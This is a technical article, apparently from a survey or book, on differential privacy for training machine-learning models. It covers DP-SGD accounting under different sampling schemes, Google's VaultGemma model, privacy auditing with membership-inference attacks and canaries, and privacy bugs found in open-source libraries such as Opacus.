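Shiva Kasiviswanathan and colleagues first showed that sampling improves privacy. In 2014 Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta combined sampling, noisy gradients and composition into a training method, but they analysed it for convex problems, whose error surfaces have a single valley. Deep networks needed far more steps, and the composition theorems of the time gave bounds on the total privacy loss that were too large to be useful.

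In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues replaced the advanced composition theorem with a program called the moments accountant, which tracks the average of e^(λL) for the privacy loss L at many values of λ. The logarithms of these averages add up from step to step, as Rényi bounds do, and Mironov's definition of Rényi differential privacy later incorporated the method. In the paper's example, with a 1% sampling rate, a noise multiplier of 4 and 10,000 steps, the advanced composition theorem gave an epsilon of 9.34 at a delta of 10^−5, while the moments accountant gave 1.26.

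That made it possible to train useful networks at a single-digit epsilon. At an epsilon of 8, Abadi and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on handwritten digits and 73% on CIFAR-10.

Numerical accountants have since lowered the totals again. For 10,000 steps that each sample examples at a rate of 1 in 10,000, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of 10^−6, a Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of 3.43 and a numerical one gives 1.96. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures and examines whether either describes the training that engineers actually run.

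### Shuffled batches

All these totals assume independent sampling, which researchers call Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Poisson sampling is harder to run efficiently because it needs random access to data that may not fit in memory, and it produces batches of varying size, which many chips can't process efficiently. Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. Many later projects did the same, assuming the difference was negligible.

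Chua and colleagues compared the two for one pass through the data in 10,000 batches, at a delta of 10^−6.

| Noise multiplier | Epsilon with Poisson sampling | Epsilon with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At the lower noise level, processing the data in a fixed, publicly known order would give an epsilon of 10.997, so shuffling adds practically no privacy.

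Shuffling fails because the batches have a fixed size. Suppose an attacker knows that every other example adds −1 to its batch total, while Alice's adds 1 if it is present and 0 if it is replaced by a blank. In batches of 100, the true total is −98 for the batch with Alice's example, or −99 if it has the blank instead, and −100 for every other batch. Her batch therefore stands out slightly even when her data are missing, which helps the attacker identify it. Under Poisson sampling, her presence does not affect which other examples are in the batch.

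The shuffling figures are lower bounds for gradients chosen to be as revealing as possible, and they assume that the attacker sees every noisy sum, so a real shuffled model may leak less. They still show that the Poisson figure isn't a valid guarantee for shuffled training, though many projects had reported it as one. At a large enough epsilon, however, shuffling has the smaller delta, because Poisson sampling can by chance use the same example many times.

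*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the privacy gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling is also substantial when training makes several passes over the data. It also presents a way to run Poisson sampling on very large datasets. The method samples in parallel across many machines, then pads small batches with blank examples and trims large ones so that the chips always process batches of the same size. Trimming complicates the privacy accounting because whether an example stays in a batch then depends on how many others were sampled.

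### Using each example a fixed number of times

Another option is to change the sampling so that it suits both the proof and the hardware. In random allocation, each example goes into exactly k of the t batches, chosen at random and independently of the other examples. When k is 1 for each pass through the data, researchers also call it balls-in-bins sampling. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026), in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, point out that the program can assign the batches for a whole pass in advance and that it uses every example. Under Poisson sampling, about 37% of the examples don't appear in a given pass.

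The proof is harder because the steps are no longer independent. If Alice's example is in batch 3, it is not in batch 4. Suppose there are ten batches and each noisy sum is a single number. All ten sums have mean 0 without her example, but with it, one of them has mean 1, and the attacker doesn't know which. The likelihood ratio for the whole release is the average of ten ratios, one for each batch her example could be in. An ordinary accountant adds logarithms of ratios, so it can't compute this average.

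In *Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation*, Feldman and Shenfeld (2026) built an accountant that adds the ratios themselves. Earlier analyses of random allocation had typically given an epsilon up to 20% above the one for Poisson sampling. With Gaussian noise and one use per example, the new bounds were never worse than Poisson's in any setting they compared. They report that their faster method of October 2026 gives similar results, with random allocation slightly better in nearly all regimes.

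*Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) explains why using each example in a fixed number of randomly chosen batches can give more privacy than Poisson sampling, which lets that number vary. When the noise is low, an attacker can nearly tell which batches contain the example, and each use adds about 1/(2σ²) to the average privacy loss, or 2 at a noise multiplier σ of 0.5. An example that Poisson sampling uses five times on average has about a 3% chance of being used ten times or more. Delta depends on such unlucky cases, and fixing the number of uses removes them. When the noise is high, the guarantee depends, to leading order, only on each example's chance of being in each batch, so the two schemes give almost the same privacy. The paper proves that the fixed scheme, with batches chosen uniformly at random, is optimal in both limits among schemes that choose each example's batches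 independently of the other examples.

They then calculated how much noise practical training runs would need. Their program handles the enormous number of possible choices of k batches recursively. At each step, the example is either in the next batch or not, and after that only the number of uses left matters. The table shows three of their settings, all with a delta of about 10^−5.

| Target epsilon | Steps | Uses per example | Noise multiplier, Poisson | Fixed uses, Rényi analysis | Fixed uses, near-exact analysis |
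|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 391 | 10 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 6,250 | 10 | 0.609 | 0.874 | 0.596 |

The largest saving is 9.6%, in the top row. The older Rényi analysis made the better scheme look worse than Poisson sampling in all three rows, so an engineer who relied on it would have picked Poisson sampling.

*Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends these tools to batches of a fixed size. It proves that accountants for random allocation still apply when the attacker can see a count for each batch, and that the privacy loss is at most roughly that of Poisson sampling applied to the same fixed-size step.

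Random allocation can also be combined with correlated noise. The weights depend on the running total of all the noisy gradients, so a program can add more noise at each step and make later noise cancel part of the earlier noise. Until recently, bounding the privacy loss of this combination required simulation, and proving a delta of 10^−8 took 100,000 times as many simulated runs as proving 10^−3. Schuchardt and Kalinin compute bounds without simulation.

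### When a Rényi accountant wins

Numerical accountants overestimate the total privacy loss when they have to use an artificial worst-case pair of distributions, although they are often called lossless. Bok found that this happens when each step draws a random batch of fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one example.

Replacing Alice's example can change the sum of clipped gradients by as much as 2C, if the two gradients point in opposite directions. For every positive epsilon, the worst case is that her example shifts the sum by the maximum while its replacement behaves like everyone else's. Composition also needs the privacy profile at negative epsilon, where the two roles are swapped. No single pair that the training can produce covers both ranges, so the analysis uses an artificial pair that overstates the privacy loss, and the excess builds up over thousands of steps.

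A Rényi accountant can use a pair that can actually occur. Bok proved that in the worst such pair, the sum without Alice's example, the sum with it and the sum with its replacement form a triangle with two sides of the maximum length, so finding that pair means searching over only one number.

For 10,000 steps at a 1% sampling rate, with a noise multiplier of 2 and a delta of 10^−5, Bok's formulas for the limit of many steps and small batches give an epsilon of about 8.3 for the lossless accountant and at most about 7.4 for the Rényi accountant. The Rényi accountant loses something in the conversion, but less than the lossless accountant loses by using the artificial pair. In short runs, the lossless accountant can give the tighter bound. Both bounds are valid, so an engineer can calculate both and report the smaller. It is an open question whether an exact method could avoid the artificial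 pair.

### Releasing only the final model

The usual accounting assumes the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step. Someone who downloads a model sees only the last set of weights, so the true privacy loss may be much lower.

A toy model shows how much lower the privacy loss can be when the attacker sees only the final weight. Suppose the model has a single weight, and each step halves it, adds a number computed from all the data, and adds noise with standard deviation σ. Removing Alice changes the added number by at most 1. If the attacker sees every step, μ is √T/σ after T steps, which is 20 for 10,000 steps with σ = 5. If the attacker sees only the final weight, the repeated halving has shrunk Alice's earlier contributions, so her total effect is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is less than 2. The halving also shrinks the earlier noise, whose total variance approaches 4σ²/3. For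 the final weight, μ is therefore at most √3/σ, or about 0.35, however long the training lasts.

This works because every step shrinks the differences that earlier steps left behind. In a convex problem, a small enough step may not shrink the distance between two sets of weights, but it never increases it. In a deep network, a step can magnify a small difference. Bok says analyses of this kind give better bounds, which sometimes stop growing with the number of steps, but need restrictive assumptions such as convexity. Research has begun to relax that assumption, but the standard accounting for large networks still goes step by step. These analyses also require the developer to keep the intermediate models secret, which rules out publishing checkpoints.

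### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At its release, the model was the largest openly available one with a differential privacy guarantee for all its training data. Researchers testing private pretraining in September 2026 still used it as their example.

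The training data are the same 13 trillion tokens that Google used for its Gemma 2 models, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. Training took 100,000 steps with batches of about 518,000 sequences, so each sequence was used about four times on average. The noise multiplier was 0.614. If an attacker knew which batches held a given sequence, four uses at this noise level would give an epsilon of about 25 at the same delta. Sampling only about one sequence in 25,000 at each step lowers epsilon to 2.

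The delta is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, so the published epsilon and delta alone don't rule out a mechanism that exposes one or two sequences in full.

Google trained VaultGemma using Poisson sampling with padded and trimmed batches, and padding made up less than 2% of them. In *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Raising epsilon soon stops helping unless the developer also adds data or computing power.

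The technical report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Percentage correct | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

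Google's own summary is that private training now gives the quality of non-private models from about five years earlier.

The largest gap in the table is on trivia, and a later study also found a gap in factual accuracy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training data as VaultGemma but twice the parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles are newer than its training data. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well ahead of GPT-2's 27.7% but behind the other Gemma models.

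Google's differentially private Gemma model showed no sign of memorisation. Google prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some continuations.

### Secrets that appear in many sequences

A guarantee for each sequence doesn't protect a secret that appears in many sequences. If a woman's address is on 200 web pages, removing one sequence has almost no effect, and the model may still learn the address from the others. Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

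When preparing the data, Google split long documents into several sequences and sampled some documents up to seven times, which added more repeats. *VaultGemma* counts each copy as a separate unit of privacy. For a sequence with seven copies, the general rule for group privacy gives an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 × 10^−5. An exact calculation for this training run would give a lower total, but Google's epsilon of 2 doesn't apply to such a sequence.

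One reply is that the model is meant to learn repeated facts. It can learn that Paris is the capital of France only because the fact appears in many sequences, and the training algorithm can't distinguish a capital city from a home address. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't help the woman with the address, who may never have agreed to any of the 200 pages.

A better approach is to change the unit that the guarantee protects. If a hospital trains on letters and knows which patient each one concerns, it can clip the combined gradient of all that patient's letters, and the guarantee then covers the patient. Sinha and McKenna recommend protecting whole users wherever data have a clear link to them. Web text has no such link, so protecting people depends partly on removing duplicates and filtering out personal details. Google filtered its data for certain personal information,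 but filtering provides no such guarantee.

Repetition may not be enough to teach a model even the facts its developer wants it to learn. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. At an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. The experiment was small, and VaultGemma did learn some facts at an epsilon of 2, presumably because its enormous batches make the noise much smaller relative to the gradient.

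### Public data that isn't private

Most developers who want a private model start with a model that someone else trained on public web text without any privacy protection, then fine-tune it on their sensitive data with DP-SGD. Abadi and colleagues did something similar in 2016, when they took part of their CIFAR-10 network from a model trained on another image collection that they treated as public.

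The objection to treating web text as public is that the people it describes may not see it that way. It includes leaked documents, old forum posts and details that other people published. *VaultGemma*, citing Florian Tramèr and colleagues, warns that calling a model private can create a false sense of security if it was pretrained on such text and only fine-tuned with differential privacy. The model may have memorised personal details during pretraining, and fine-tuning does not erase them. If the weights are public, anyone can search them for those details.

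Defenders of the practice can reply that the guarantee is still correct for the fine-tuning data, which are usually the more sensitive part. A model pretrained on public data also has less to learn through the noise, because it has already learned the language and most general facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. Private fine-tuning left the model's earlier knowledge largely intact but added little new knowledge. For articles on AI, the share of supported claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% after fine-tuning without privacy. With privacy, it was 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8.

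Private fine-tuning is still worthwhile, but its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and descriptions of the model should say so. The sensitive data must also be absent from the pretraining data. If a patient's letter had already leaked onto the web and into the original model, an epsilon of 8 for fine-tuning wouldn't limit what that model had learned from it. A hospital could accurately say that its fine-tuning has an epsilon of 8 for each patient's letters, with no guarantee for anything the original developer collected.

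## Testing a privacy bound by attacking the system

A privacy accountant calculates an upper limit on a mechanism's privacy loss. The true loss may be much lower, or it may be higher if the program doesn't do what the proof assumes. Researchers can estimate a lower limit with an audit. They attack the mechanism, measure how often the attack succeeds, and calculate the smallest epsilon consistent with that success rate.

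### From error rates to a lower bound

Suppose an auditor trains a model many times, sometimes with a particular example in the data and sometimes without it. A membership inference attack flags the models it classifies as trained on the example. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the example that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained with the example that it fails to flag.

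The flagged models form a set of outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them. The probability of a flag is 1 − FNR with the example and FPR without it, which gives

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ,

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR).

The same bound applies to the set of models the attack doesn't flag, with the two error rates swapped, so the auditor can report the larger of the two lower bounds on epsilon. Suppose the attack misses 5% of the models trained with the example and wrongly flags 2% of those trained without it. If delta is tiny, epsilon is at least ln(0.95/0.02), or about 3.9, so a developer who claims an epsilon of 2 for this mechanism is wrong.

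However, the auditor can only estimate the two rates, and luck could make the attack look better than it is. Auditors therefore usually calculate a confidence interval for each rate with the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, and put the upper ends of both intervals into the formula. With 95% intervals, the resulting bound is too high at most 5% of the time. The table shows how the bound changes with the number of runs when the observed error rates stay at 2% and 5%.

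| Runs of each kind | False positives | Misses | Lower bound on epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 500 | 3.7 |

An auditor needs many runs to show that epsilon is large, even if the attack never makes a mistake. After n runs of each kind without an error, the upper limit on each error rate is about 3.7/n. The auditor needs 30 error-free runs of each kind to show that epsilon is at least 2, 204 to show that it is at least 4, and about 11,000 to show that it is at least 8.

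Gaussian noise is harder to audit because the outputs that determine epsilon at a small delta are very rare. A single count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 has an epsilon of about 2 at a delta of 10^−5. To show this directly, the auditor must flag only published values above 15.5, which occur about nine times in 100,000 runs when the true count is 8 and about once when it is 7. An auditor who instead accepts a false positive rate of 10% detects 21.7% of the cases where the count is 8, and the formula gives an epsilon of only 0.8. But if the auditor assumes that the noise is Gaussian, the same two rates imply a μ of 0.5, and hence the full epsilon of 2. Audits that make this assumption need far fewer runs, but they no longer test whether the noise is Gaussian.

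An upper bound on epsilon is tight when an audit finds a matching lower bound. If an attack shows that epsilon is at least 7.9 and the proof shows that it is at most 8, a better proof could lower the upper bound by at most 0.1.

### Attackers who choose the data

Matthew Jagielski and colleagues brought audits to machine learning in 2020 by planting poisoned examples in the training data and checking whether they could detect those examples from the model. In 2021, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested a series of increasingly strong attackers. The strongest reached the upper bound on privacy loss that the accountant had calculated for DP-SGD. In that test, one of the two neighbouring datasets was empty and the other held a single example, so no other gradients hid it.

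In 2023 Nasr and colleagues put a canary, an example designed to be easy to detect, in every batch. Their attacker saw the noisy sum from each step and measured how far it pointed in the direction of the canary's gradient. They fitted a Gaussian curve to these measurements instead of counting rare events. The results were again close to the proved bounds, and the method could find bugs that earlier audits would have missed.

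These experiments showed that the standard accounting for DP-SGD doesn't overstate the privacy loss against an attacker who sees every step and controls the data. Proving a lower total therefore requires assuming a weaker attacker or a more ordinary dataset.

### Many canaries in one training run

Training a model thousands of times is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski found a way to audit with a single training run. The auditor creates many canaries, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and trains the model once. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included and may skip any that are uncertain.

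With pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), because the coin toss gives even odds beforehand. The three researchers proved that the auditor is no more likely to reach any given number of correct guesses than if each guess were an independent toss with that probability, even though all the canaries influence the same model. If the auditor makes guesses for 100 canaries and gets 95 right, epsilon is at least 2.2 with 95% confidence. If all 100 guesses are right, epsilon is at least 3.5 with the same confidence.

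This method gives loose results for Gaussian noise. A Gaussian mechanism with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10^−5 has a μ of 1.67, so the best guess about a canary is right only 80% of the time, which corresponds to a pure epsilon of 1.4. Guessing only about the canaries with the most extreme scores helps, but each guess still reduces a detailed score to yes or no.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores themselves. At each step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in a canary's direction. The score is the sum of these measurements over the whole run, divided by the square root of the number of steps. It is pure noise if the canary is absent, and every batch that contains the canary pushes it up. Suppose the clipping limit and the noise multiplier are both 1, and training takes 2,500 steps at a 1% sampling rate. The scores with and without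 the canary then have standard deviations of about 1 and averages that are √2,500 × 0.01 = 0.5 apart, which gives a μ of about 0.5, or an epsilon of about 2. The auditor estimates the mean and variance of both groups and reports the lowest epsilon that fits within the margin of error.

They compared three audits that each used a single run, on an image classifier with a proved epsilon of 8.

| Audit | Lower bound on epsilon |
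|---|---|
| Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's guesses | about 3.3 |
| A later analysis of the guesses using trade-off curves | about 4.7 |
| Gaussian scores | about 6.7 |

The Gaussian result assumes that the canary's gradient always reaches the clipping limit and that the other examples contribute nothing in its direction. Agrawal and colleagues guaranteed the first by using an artificial gradient with a single non-zero entry, and they checked the second by experiment. The scores are only approximately Gaussian, but for their settings they calculated an error about a thousand times smaller than delta. The auditor has to see the noisy gradients, so a company could run this audit on its own training, but an outsider with only the finished model could not.

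### Auditing a model that is already trained

Outsiders can't randomly choose the training data for a model that a company has already trained, but they may know some texts that were in the data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and some that were not, such as pages written later. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) examines what comparing the two groups can prove.

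The audit is difficult because the two groups of texts differ regardless of the model. If the known members are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, anyone could tell them apart by vocabulary and topic without looking at the model. A careless auditor would then report a privacy leak even in a program that ignores its data and always returns the same output.

The correction relies on a propensity score, the probability that a text is a member given only its own features. Suppose this probability is 80% for some group of texts, and an auditor who also uses the model guesses correctly for 90% of them. If the auditor wrongly assumed even odds at the start, this accuracy would imply an epsilon of at least ln 9, or 2.2. But the odds were already 4 to 1, and the model raised them to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25, which implies only that epsilon is at least ln 2.25, or 0.8.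 One of the paper's two methods makes a similar adjustment to each guess.

Their other method treats the difference between the groups as a mechanism composed with the model and subtracts its contribution from the total. In Gaussian terms, if the attack reaches a μ of 1.5 and the texts alone would give 1.2, the model contributes √(1.5² − 1.2²) = 0.9. The resulting estimate can be far too cautious when the groups differ a lot.

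Cebere and colleagues obtained meaningful lower bounds for an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model, using synthetic images and generated text as the non-members. The method's weak point is that the auditor has to estimate the propensity score. If the estimate misses a difference between members and non-members that the attack detects, the audit wrongly attributes that difference to the model. Their procedure allows for the estimate's statistical uncertainty and rejects scores that fail a validity check, but it doesn't solve the problem when the two groups barely overlap.

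### Auditing the Rényi bound

Many accountants track Rényi divergences, and auditors can test those directly. Kim, Varshney and Alabi (2026), in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning*, train models with and without a canary, record each final model's loss on the canary, and estimate the divergence between the two groups of losses. Their estimate uses a formula in which any function g of the output gives a lower bound. At order 2, with P and Q as the two output distributions, the formula is

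D₂ ≥ 2 × ln(E_Q[e^g]) − ln(E_P[e^(2g)]).

If g is the privacy loss, the bound is exact. For randomised response with a 3/4 chance of a true answer, it gives 0.85. If g is half the privacy loss, it gives 0.73, which is lower but still valid. Kim and colleagues train a neural network to find a good g. They also prove that no method can reach the same accuracy with fewer samples, up to logarithmic factors.

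The attacker in this audit sees only the final model but chooses the starting weights. DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting weights, so the auditor can choose weights that make the model as sensitive as possible to the canary. Kim and colleagues did this by pretraining on a separate part of the data, and report higher lower bounds than earlier audits of this kind on two image datasets. They tested only orders up to 2 because the estimates become unreliable above that. At a delta of 10^−5, accountants usually get the best epsilon from higher orders, so the method tests only part of what the accountant relies on.

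### Reporting the best of many attacks

Every attack that produces a score needs a threshold above which it flags a model. Auditors often try many thresholds and report the one with the highest lower bound, which makes the true confidence level lower than the stated one. If each of ten independent audits has a 5% chance of giving a bound that is too high, the highest bound is too high about 40% of the time. Bounds from different thresholds on the same scores are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it doesn't vanish.

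Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated the results of earlier audits. The reported lower bounds exceeded the proved upper bound up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed, and valid lower bounds were 5% to 93% smaller than the reported ones. Audits that use a single training run have a similar problem when the auditor picks the number of guesses that gives the best result. Few people noticed because most attacks gave lower bounds so far below the proved upper bound that an inflated result still looked plausible.

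The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error probability by the number of thresholds. In the earlier example with 1,000 runs of each kind, an auditor who tried 50 thresholds would have to lower the bound from 3.4 to about 3.2. Alternatively, the auditor can choose the threshold on one half of the runs and calculate the bound on the other. Dorseuil and colleagues point out that the error matters in both uses of an audit, since an inflated bound can make a loose proof look tight or make a correct program appear to violate its privacy guarantee.

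### Why realistic attacks find less

The documentation of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, describes epsilon as a conservative upper bound and mentions growing evidence that the observable loss can be much smaller. In the tight audits, where the measured loss comes close to the bound, the attackers watch every training step, know the other examples, and insert a canary whose gradient has the maximum length. An ordinary attacker has only the finished model and wants to know about an ordinary record, whose gradient may be short and similar to many others.

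Hiding the intermediate steps can greatly reduce the privacy loss. In 2025, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues proposed a rough estimate that treats the model as if it were linear. Each example's gradient is then the same at every step, and the final weights reveal only the sum of all the noisy gradient sums. VaultGemma used each sequence about four times in 100,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.614. Under this estimate, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 0.614 × √100,000, or 194 times the clipping limit, while four uses of a sequence would shift the total by at most four times that limit. This gives a μ of 0.02 and an epsilon of about 0.1 at the published delta, compared with the proved bound of 2.0.

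Such an estimate is not a guarantee, because deep networks are not linear. Steinke and colleagues found that it predicted the results of audits on several training procedures, but they also constructed artificial cases in which the true leakage was higher than estimated. A developer could use the estimate to choose a noise level worth testing, but couldn't promise the smaller epsilon to the people whose data was used.

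A weak result from a realistic attack is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the proved bound is loose for this kind of release, that the attacked records were easy to hide, or that the attack was poor. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr's re-examination of defences showed how misleading poor attacks can be. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit on epsilon, but a successful one with a valid confidence interval gives lasting evidence of a lower limit, because no later discovery can make the mechanism more private.

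### Searching code for errors

This asymmetry makes audits more useful for finding errors than for certifying safety. But an attack on a whole system can reveal a violation without showing which line of code caused it. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, built a tool that checks the program's internal steps instead. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset using the recorded outputs in place of new ones. Everything computed from those outputs should be identical in both runs. If the program takes a different path, private data have influenced a step that was supposed to be independent of them.

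The tool also compares the numbers that enter each noisy step. In the paper's example, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds Laplace noise scaled for a sensitivity of 1. One extra record changes the doubled count by 2, so the true epsilon is 2 when the program claims 1.

The researchers tested 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. The linear regression in diffprivlib calculated a sensitivity from the lower limit of a feature but ignored the upper one. For ages between 0 and 100, that gives a sensitivity of 0 instead of 10,000, so the program adds no noise. A synthetic data tool from MOSTLY AI ran two noisy steps on the same column but counted the epsilon of only one. SmartNoise limited the influence of outliers but then computed its statistics from the original data.

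They stopped at the first error in each program, so the programs may contain more. They found no violations in several tools, including TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy, but stress that this doesn't prove the tools correct. A test covers only the datasets and paths the auditor tried, and could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

### Dividing by the batch size

One of the 13 violations was in Opacus, in the step of DP-SGD that divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size. The standard proof covers the noisy sum and treats the division as post-processing. This is correct only if the divisor is a fixed, public number. If the program calculates it from the size of the dataset, and neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a person, the divisor depends on whether that person is in the dataset.

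Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, worked out how dividing the noisy sum of gradients by the batch size can reveal whether Alice's record is in the dataset. Suppose a dataset has four records without Alice and five with her, every batch contains all the records, and the noise in each entry of the sum has a standard deviation of 1. After the division, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 without Alice and 0.2 with her. An attacker who knows the other gradients can subtract them and measure the spread of the remaining numbers. For a model with 100 weights, this measurement is accurate to about 7%, so a difference of 20% is detectable. The attack would work even if Alice's own gradient were zero.

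The difference in noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but the measurement becomes more precise as the model grows. With 60,000 records and 1.5 million weights, the noise changes by 0.0017% and the measurement is accurate to 0.058%, so this effect alone gives one step a μ of about 0.03. With a sampling rate of 0.5% and a noise multiplier of 10, the standard analysis gives a μ of about 0.0005 per step. Over 200 steps, the total would be about 0.4 from this effect, compared with 0.007 under the standard analysis.

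Wang and colleagues chose a noise multiplier of 10 because a strong claimed guarantee makes the discrepancy easier to see. Their proof that the claimed guarantee fails applies when every batch contains the whole dataset. At lower sampling rates, their formula describes an attacker who also learns which records are in each batch. It shows that the usual proof doesn't cover the program, but the actual leak may be smaller than the formula gives.

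They then audited the training steps of four published methods, with 10,000 trials for each result. All four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. These experiments covered single steps on datasets of four and five images, because the audit takes too much computation on larger ones. For the three methods built on Opacus, they reimplemented the step with a version of the library that matched the description in each paper, which was not always the version the original developers had used.

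Recent versions of Opacus divide by the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. Wang and colleagues list this for versions 1.0 to 1.5.4, although they date it only from version 1.5 in their introduction. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, the rounded number changes only once every 200 records, so for most dataset sizes adding one person has no effect on it. But differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets. The divisor is 700 for 140,199 records and 701 for 140,200. For this pair, the calculation for a model with 1.5 million weights gives a μ of about 2.5 at every step.

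Tudor Cebere had reported the problem to the Opacus project in 2023, after an audit on a small dataset found an epsilon of about 2.5 where the library's accountant gave 1.2. In that audit, the accountant's total was tight for large datasets. Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion, and they attribute the difference to the size of the model, since the earlier tests had only a few output numbers. Cebere's group wrote in February 2026 that the developers had still not fixed the problem. The developers do not seem to have replied publicly on the substance. PyPI, the Python package index, lists a newer version, 1.6.0, which Wang and colleagues did not examine.

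The attack poses limited practical danger because it reveals the size of the dataset, which many developers publish anyway, and requires access to the noisy gradients. If neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record, they have the same size, so the expected batch size can't be used to tell them apart. But Opacus calculates its epsilon for adding or removing a record, and under that definition the reported epsilon can be too low. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the divisor without looking at the data, or by setting Opacus to use the sum of the gradients instead of the default average.

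### Noise from a real computer

An older error affects even a single noisy count. The proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes that the noise can be any real number, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that the usual way of adding Laplace noise skips some values, and that which values it skips depends on the true answer.

Suppose a crude generator always produces noise that is a multiple of 0.3. If the true number of referrals is 8, the office might publish 8.3. If it is 7, the office can never publish 8.3, because the noise would have to be 1.3. Anyone who sees 8.3 knows that the five-year-old was referred, however large the noise usually is. The gaps between the values a real generator can produce are far smaller and irregular, but an attacker can calculate them. An audit that only checks whether the published value is above 7.5 would find nothing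 wrong.

Programmers can avoid the gaps by generating whole-number noise exactly, for example the geometric noise that reaches the optimal composition bound, or by rounding the result to a coarse grid in a way that the proof covers. Special values such as "not a number" cause similar trouble. Many programs limit a number by checking whether it is above a maximum, and "not a number" always passes that check. Of the libraries that Cebere's group tested with such entries, only Google's handled them correctly every time.

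### Proofs that a computer checks

Tests can only find errors that they happen to trigger. The alternative is to write the mechanism in a language that lets a computer check a proof of its privacy. In a simple version, the checker tracks the sensitivity of every quantity, so it would reject the program that doubled the count but added noise for a sensitivity of 1. The check happens before anyone runs the program, and the result holds for all possible datasets.

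Cebere and colleagues report that few developers use these languages, because they are hard to learn and existing systems would need rewriting. Libraries such as OpenDP and Tumult Analytics offer a compromise. Programmers combine approved components and the library tracks the sensitivity and total loss, but the guarantee depends on the components being correct. Zero-knowledge proofs can convince an outsider that a company ran the mechanism it described, but not that the mechanism is private.

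A checked proof also covers only what its authors included. If it treats the noise as a real number, the program can still have Mironov's gaps, so the proof has to include the code that generates the noise. If it assumes that neighbouring datasets have the same size, the proof allows a program to divide by the number of records, and the company can't claim that the result hides whether someone took part.

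## How large an epsilon still protects people

A program can add noise correctly and still have an epsilon that seems too large to protect anyone. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues asked 12 specialists in differential privacy which values were normal, and the answers ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five considered 4 or less common or ideal, two found values up to 10 reasonable, and one accepted up to 20 for data with many attributes. One of those who accepted 10 said that anything above it is "basically no privacy". Apple has allowed an epsilon of 16 a day for a feature that learns new words from what people type.

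### The case against large epsilons

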